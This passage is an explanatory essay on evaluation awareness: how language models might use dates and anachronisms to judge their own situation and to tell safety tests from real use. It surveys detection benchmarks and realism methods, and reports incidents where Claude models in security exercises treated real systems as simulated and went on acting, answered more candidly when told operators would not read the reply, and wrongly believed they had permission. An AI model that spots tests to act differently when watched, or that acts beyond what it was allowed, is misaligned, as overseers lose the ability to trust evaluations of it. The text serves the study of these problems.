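Similarly, a model may have learned that people use language models for a year or more after training ends, and may give its own cutoff correctly. If it doesn't apply the first fact to itself, it may still take the last year in its training text for the present. Gemini 3 seems to have made this mistake when it rejected November 2025 as the current date. A question about what existed in 1924 doesn't require the model to apply such facts to itself, because the question supplies the as-of date. The model can answer without any information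 about when or where it is running.

Berglund and colleagues thought that base models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best, so they tested a simpler ability that it depends on, acting on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention. They fine-tuned models on statements about invented chatbots, such as that Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The model had to recall both facts and answer in German, without writing out any steps.

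The models failed when the training text worded each description only one way. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they began to succeed on questions that named the chatbot and partly succeeded on questions that named only the company. A model writing as an engineer of 1861 must also use what it knows without a reminder.

### Early tests of whether a model can place itself

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) used news articles to test whether a model could apply its own cutoff in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. In an experiment added after the paper first appeared, they gave a March 2023 version of GPT-4 the first three paragraphs of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and the others from 2023. They asked it whether each text could be part of GPT-4's pre-training data.

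GPT-4 was right about all ten, a result that guessing would produce less than once in 1,000 attempts. It cited its September 2021 cutoff to rule out the later articles. When the researchers removed all the dates, GPT-4 got six right, gave three ambiguous answers and made one mistake. It pointed out, for example, that someone in an article had held a different job before September 2021.

This is an anachronism test in which the as-of date is the model's own cutoff, so it requires some self-location. However, the articles were easy to sort because 2020 and 2023 are both well away from September 2021. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI may have supplied the cutoff in a hidden prompt or in fine-tuning. They would still count the result as situational awareness, because GPT-4 used the information to reach a conclusion instead of just repeating it.

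A model can draw only limited conclusions from such a comparison. An article from 2023 can't have been in GPT-4's pre-training data, but an article from 2020 could have come from either the training data or a user. The model also can't use a recent article to tell a test from real use, since testers can use recent articles too. And the method fails if the model misstates its own cutoff, as many do. In Pęzik and colleagues' table, Claude 3 Opus puts its cutoff in 2021, about two years too early, so it would have concluded that articles from 2022 weren't in its training data when they may well have been.

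The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) covered more of situational awareness. One of its seven components shows a model a short text and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use. For *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an adapted version of these questions to 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. One question asks whether the model's answer to a given text would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. The median model outperformed the human participants (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students) on these questions, but not on any of the other 12 abilities compared.

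That result is less surprising than it sounds, because few people have seen much of the text that developers use to train and test language models. The benchmark's overall score for situational awareness is also a poor measure of the ability Berglund and colleagues defined. It averages the questions about tests and real use with questions about cause and effect, planning and misuse, which a model can answer without any information about its own situation.

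### How a wrong date can give a test away

Many safety tests put a model in an invented scenario, with emails, files and computer systems that look real, to see what it would do if its actions had consequences. The people or models who write these scenarios sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a scenario contains an email dated Tuesday, 14 March 2026. That day was a Saturday, so a model that works out the weekday has a reason to suspect that the email is fake.

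By Bayes's rule, how strongly a small error in a date suggests a test depends on how much more common such errors are in tests than in real use. If one test in 50 contains such an error, and one real conversation in 1,000 does (both figures are invented), seeing one multiplies the odds of a test by 20. A model that started with a 1 percent chance of a test should then put it at about 17 percent, and one that started at 50 percent should put it at about 95 percent.

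Once a model suspects that it is being tested, the test measures how it behaves under that suspicion. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that the model might then behave better than usual in order to pass, or worse because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

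Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, though. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A high rate of suspicion therefore makes a safety result harder to interpret, but doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong.

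### How often do models recognise a test?

Estimates of evaluation awareness, a model's belief or suspicion that it is being tested, depend heavily on how researchers measure it. One method is to count how often a model mentions the possibility without being asked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models did so in 17 to 21 percent of simulated safety tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These counts are a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

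Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper bound. *EvalDetectBench* contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the main aim was to get a task done or to measure performance. The share of answers that point to a test becomes the transcript's score. The researchers then compare the two groups:

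AUROC = P(test scores higher than real use) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A model that guessed would score 0.5, and one that ranked every test above every real conversation would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored higher than the earlier ones, so models released since then may well do better.

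Style affects these scores too. Every model that read the transcripts scored those written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores for real conversations. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to the models' writing and less to users' requests, and they correct for part of it. Anachronism tests have the same problem when genuine and machine-written passages differ in style.

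The benchmark also doesn't require self-location. A model that sorts finished transcripts shows that it knows what tests look like, but it doesn't have to notice that it is being tested during a conversation. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognize tests when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This is reasonable, but success when asked is weaker evidence about what the model does unprompted.

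Internal probes don't require asking the model anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on six models could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each model. As with the probes for dates, this shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

None of these scores separates the effect of dates from that of other clues. A transcript may look like a test because the user is too polite, the task is too neat or the names are too generic. To measure how much dates contribute, researchers would have to change only the dates.

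### Making tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make simulated tests more realistic. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, called the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of any software the tested model tries to use. To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

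Their main method uses more computation on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four actions, and a copy of the tested model criticises each one so that the auditor can rewrite it. After two rounds, the copy compares the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows how often the model chose the test as the more realistic transcript.

| Tested model | Standard test | With criticism and rewriting |
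|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four results improved but remain far below 50 percent. Some of the improvement may be specific to the tested model's preferences, because copies of it chose the auditor's actions and then judged the transcripts.

For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the tested model inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, but none of the other four models went above 3 percent. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

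Greater realism also changed the results. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the more realistic tests, largely because they rarely created the circumstances for drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the standard tests had often provoked. Sonnet 4.6 showed more worrying behaviour, because it often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. The realistic tests were also less closely tied to the subjects they were meant to cover. Making a test more realistic may therefore change what it measures, as well as removing clues that it is a test.

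Anachronism detection could help a little with this work. Before running a test, the designers could ask a model to find dates, products and events that don't fit together, and they could then fix them. They would need to tell the model the intended date and check its objections, since a model with an outdated idea of the present might object to dates that are right.

### When real evidence looks staged

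Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

A correct date contributed to the confusion because two models treated it as an anachronism. Anthropic's earlier report from July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Claude Mythos 5 realised that it might be on the real internet and then argued itself out of the idea. It did so partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had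 staged them. In a separate incident, an internal research model considered whether the whole exercise was running in a sealed replica of the world with its date set in the future.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of cases. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72 percent and didn't address the question in the other 27 percent. For the research model, the corresponding figures were 66 percent in isolation and 31 percent while it was actively considering the question.

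This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies hadn't seen the instructions. If a model has good reason to think it is in a simulation, realistic output is weak evidence against that, since a good simulation would produce the same output. In July, Anthropic called the models' mistake "arguably" reasonable and blamed it mostly on the configuration error.

Further experiments led Anthropic to a less charitable view. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27 percent of its answers when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13 percent otherwise. The evidence about its surroundings was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Anthropic also replayed one moment from the incident with stronger signs of a real system. Mythos 5 then mentioned that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays,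 up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without those signs. A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by the same route. Anthropic concluded that it should have been more cautious about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its surroundings were real but misjudged what it was allowed to do in them. In follow-up questions, it correctly answered that its target was a real company 89 percent of the time, but it also answered that it had permission to be there 75 percent of the time. No test of dates would reveal this mistake.

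Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations. Such a model would already assign a high probability to being tested, so a date that merely looked too late could be enough for it to conclude that it was.

The same bias is hard to study safely because researchers would normally study it in a simulation. Anthropic later built 12 simulated scenarios to bring out biased reasoning. In one, the environment gave the date as 1 August 2026, but a model took 2025 to be the actual year and argued that the certificates would have been from 2025 if the internet were real. The model correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, but it relied on a mistaken belief about the year. A test that only checked whether the model recognised a simulation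 would have counted this as a success.

The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 showed less biased reasoning in these scenarios. Their median score was 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4 for Mythos 5. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that they would recognise the real internet in a similar incident.

### What would link the two abilities?

Recognising an anachronism and recognising a test can both depend on knowing dates and comparing them. A model that can't work out the weekday of 14 March 2026 won't notice when a test email gives the wrong one, whatever it knows about its own situation. But a test on historical prose doesn't require the model to apply any date to itself, so a model may score highly because it knows history, even if it has no idea what the current date is.

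Some evidence suggests that anachronism detection and situational awareness don't always go together. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model could state one current year while its tenses implied another, so even its answer about the present date may not match the rest of its behaviour. A model with poor historical knowledge could also recognise its situation well if its prompt gave its name, its purpose and the date.

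The studies described here measure the two abilities separately. The simplest way to connect them would be to score many models on both and calculate the correlation, but more capable models tend to do better on most tests. A partial correlation removes the part that general ability can explain. If A is the score for detecting anachronisms, S the score for situational awareness and G a measure of general ability, then:

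r(AS, given G) = (r(AS) − r(AG) × r(SG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²)(1 − r(SG)²))

Suppose that A and S have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. The partial correlation between A and S, controlling for general ability, is then only 0.17. With 12 models, the number in *EvalDetectBench*, the partial correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so this approach would need many more models.

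An experiment within a single model would be more informative. Researchers could start with several hundred conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and make four versions of each:

- the original conversation
- one with an impossible date
- one with an error that has nothing to do with time, such as a sum that doesn't add up
- one with a correct date from after the model's cutoff

The model would continue each conversation from the point of the change. The researchers would record whether it suspected a test and whether its behaviour changed. In a separate session, they would ask it directly whether the altered passage contained an anachronism.

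Suppose the model suspected a test in 10 percent of the original conversations and 15 percent of those with a wrong sum. If suspicion rose to 40 percent for impossible dates that it could identify when asked, but only to 14 percent for those it couldn't, that would be good evidence that it uses anachronisms to judge its situation. If suspicion also rose for correct dates after its cutoff, the model would be using anachronisms badly, as Mythos 5 did. Varying style and content independently, as in the ferrite rod example, would help rule out that the model was reacting only to wording.

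Counting a model's unprompted remarks would miss some of its suspicion, but asking about suspicion might create it. Asking the same question about all four versions would reduce this problem, because the test depends on the differences between them. Those differences wouldn't change if the question raised suspicion equally in every version.

A model might also detect every impossible date when asked but show no extra suspicion during the conversations. That could mean it doesn't apply what it knows to its own situation, but it could also be a sensible judgment, since real people often get the day of the week wrong.
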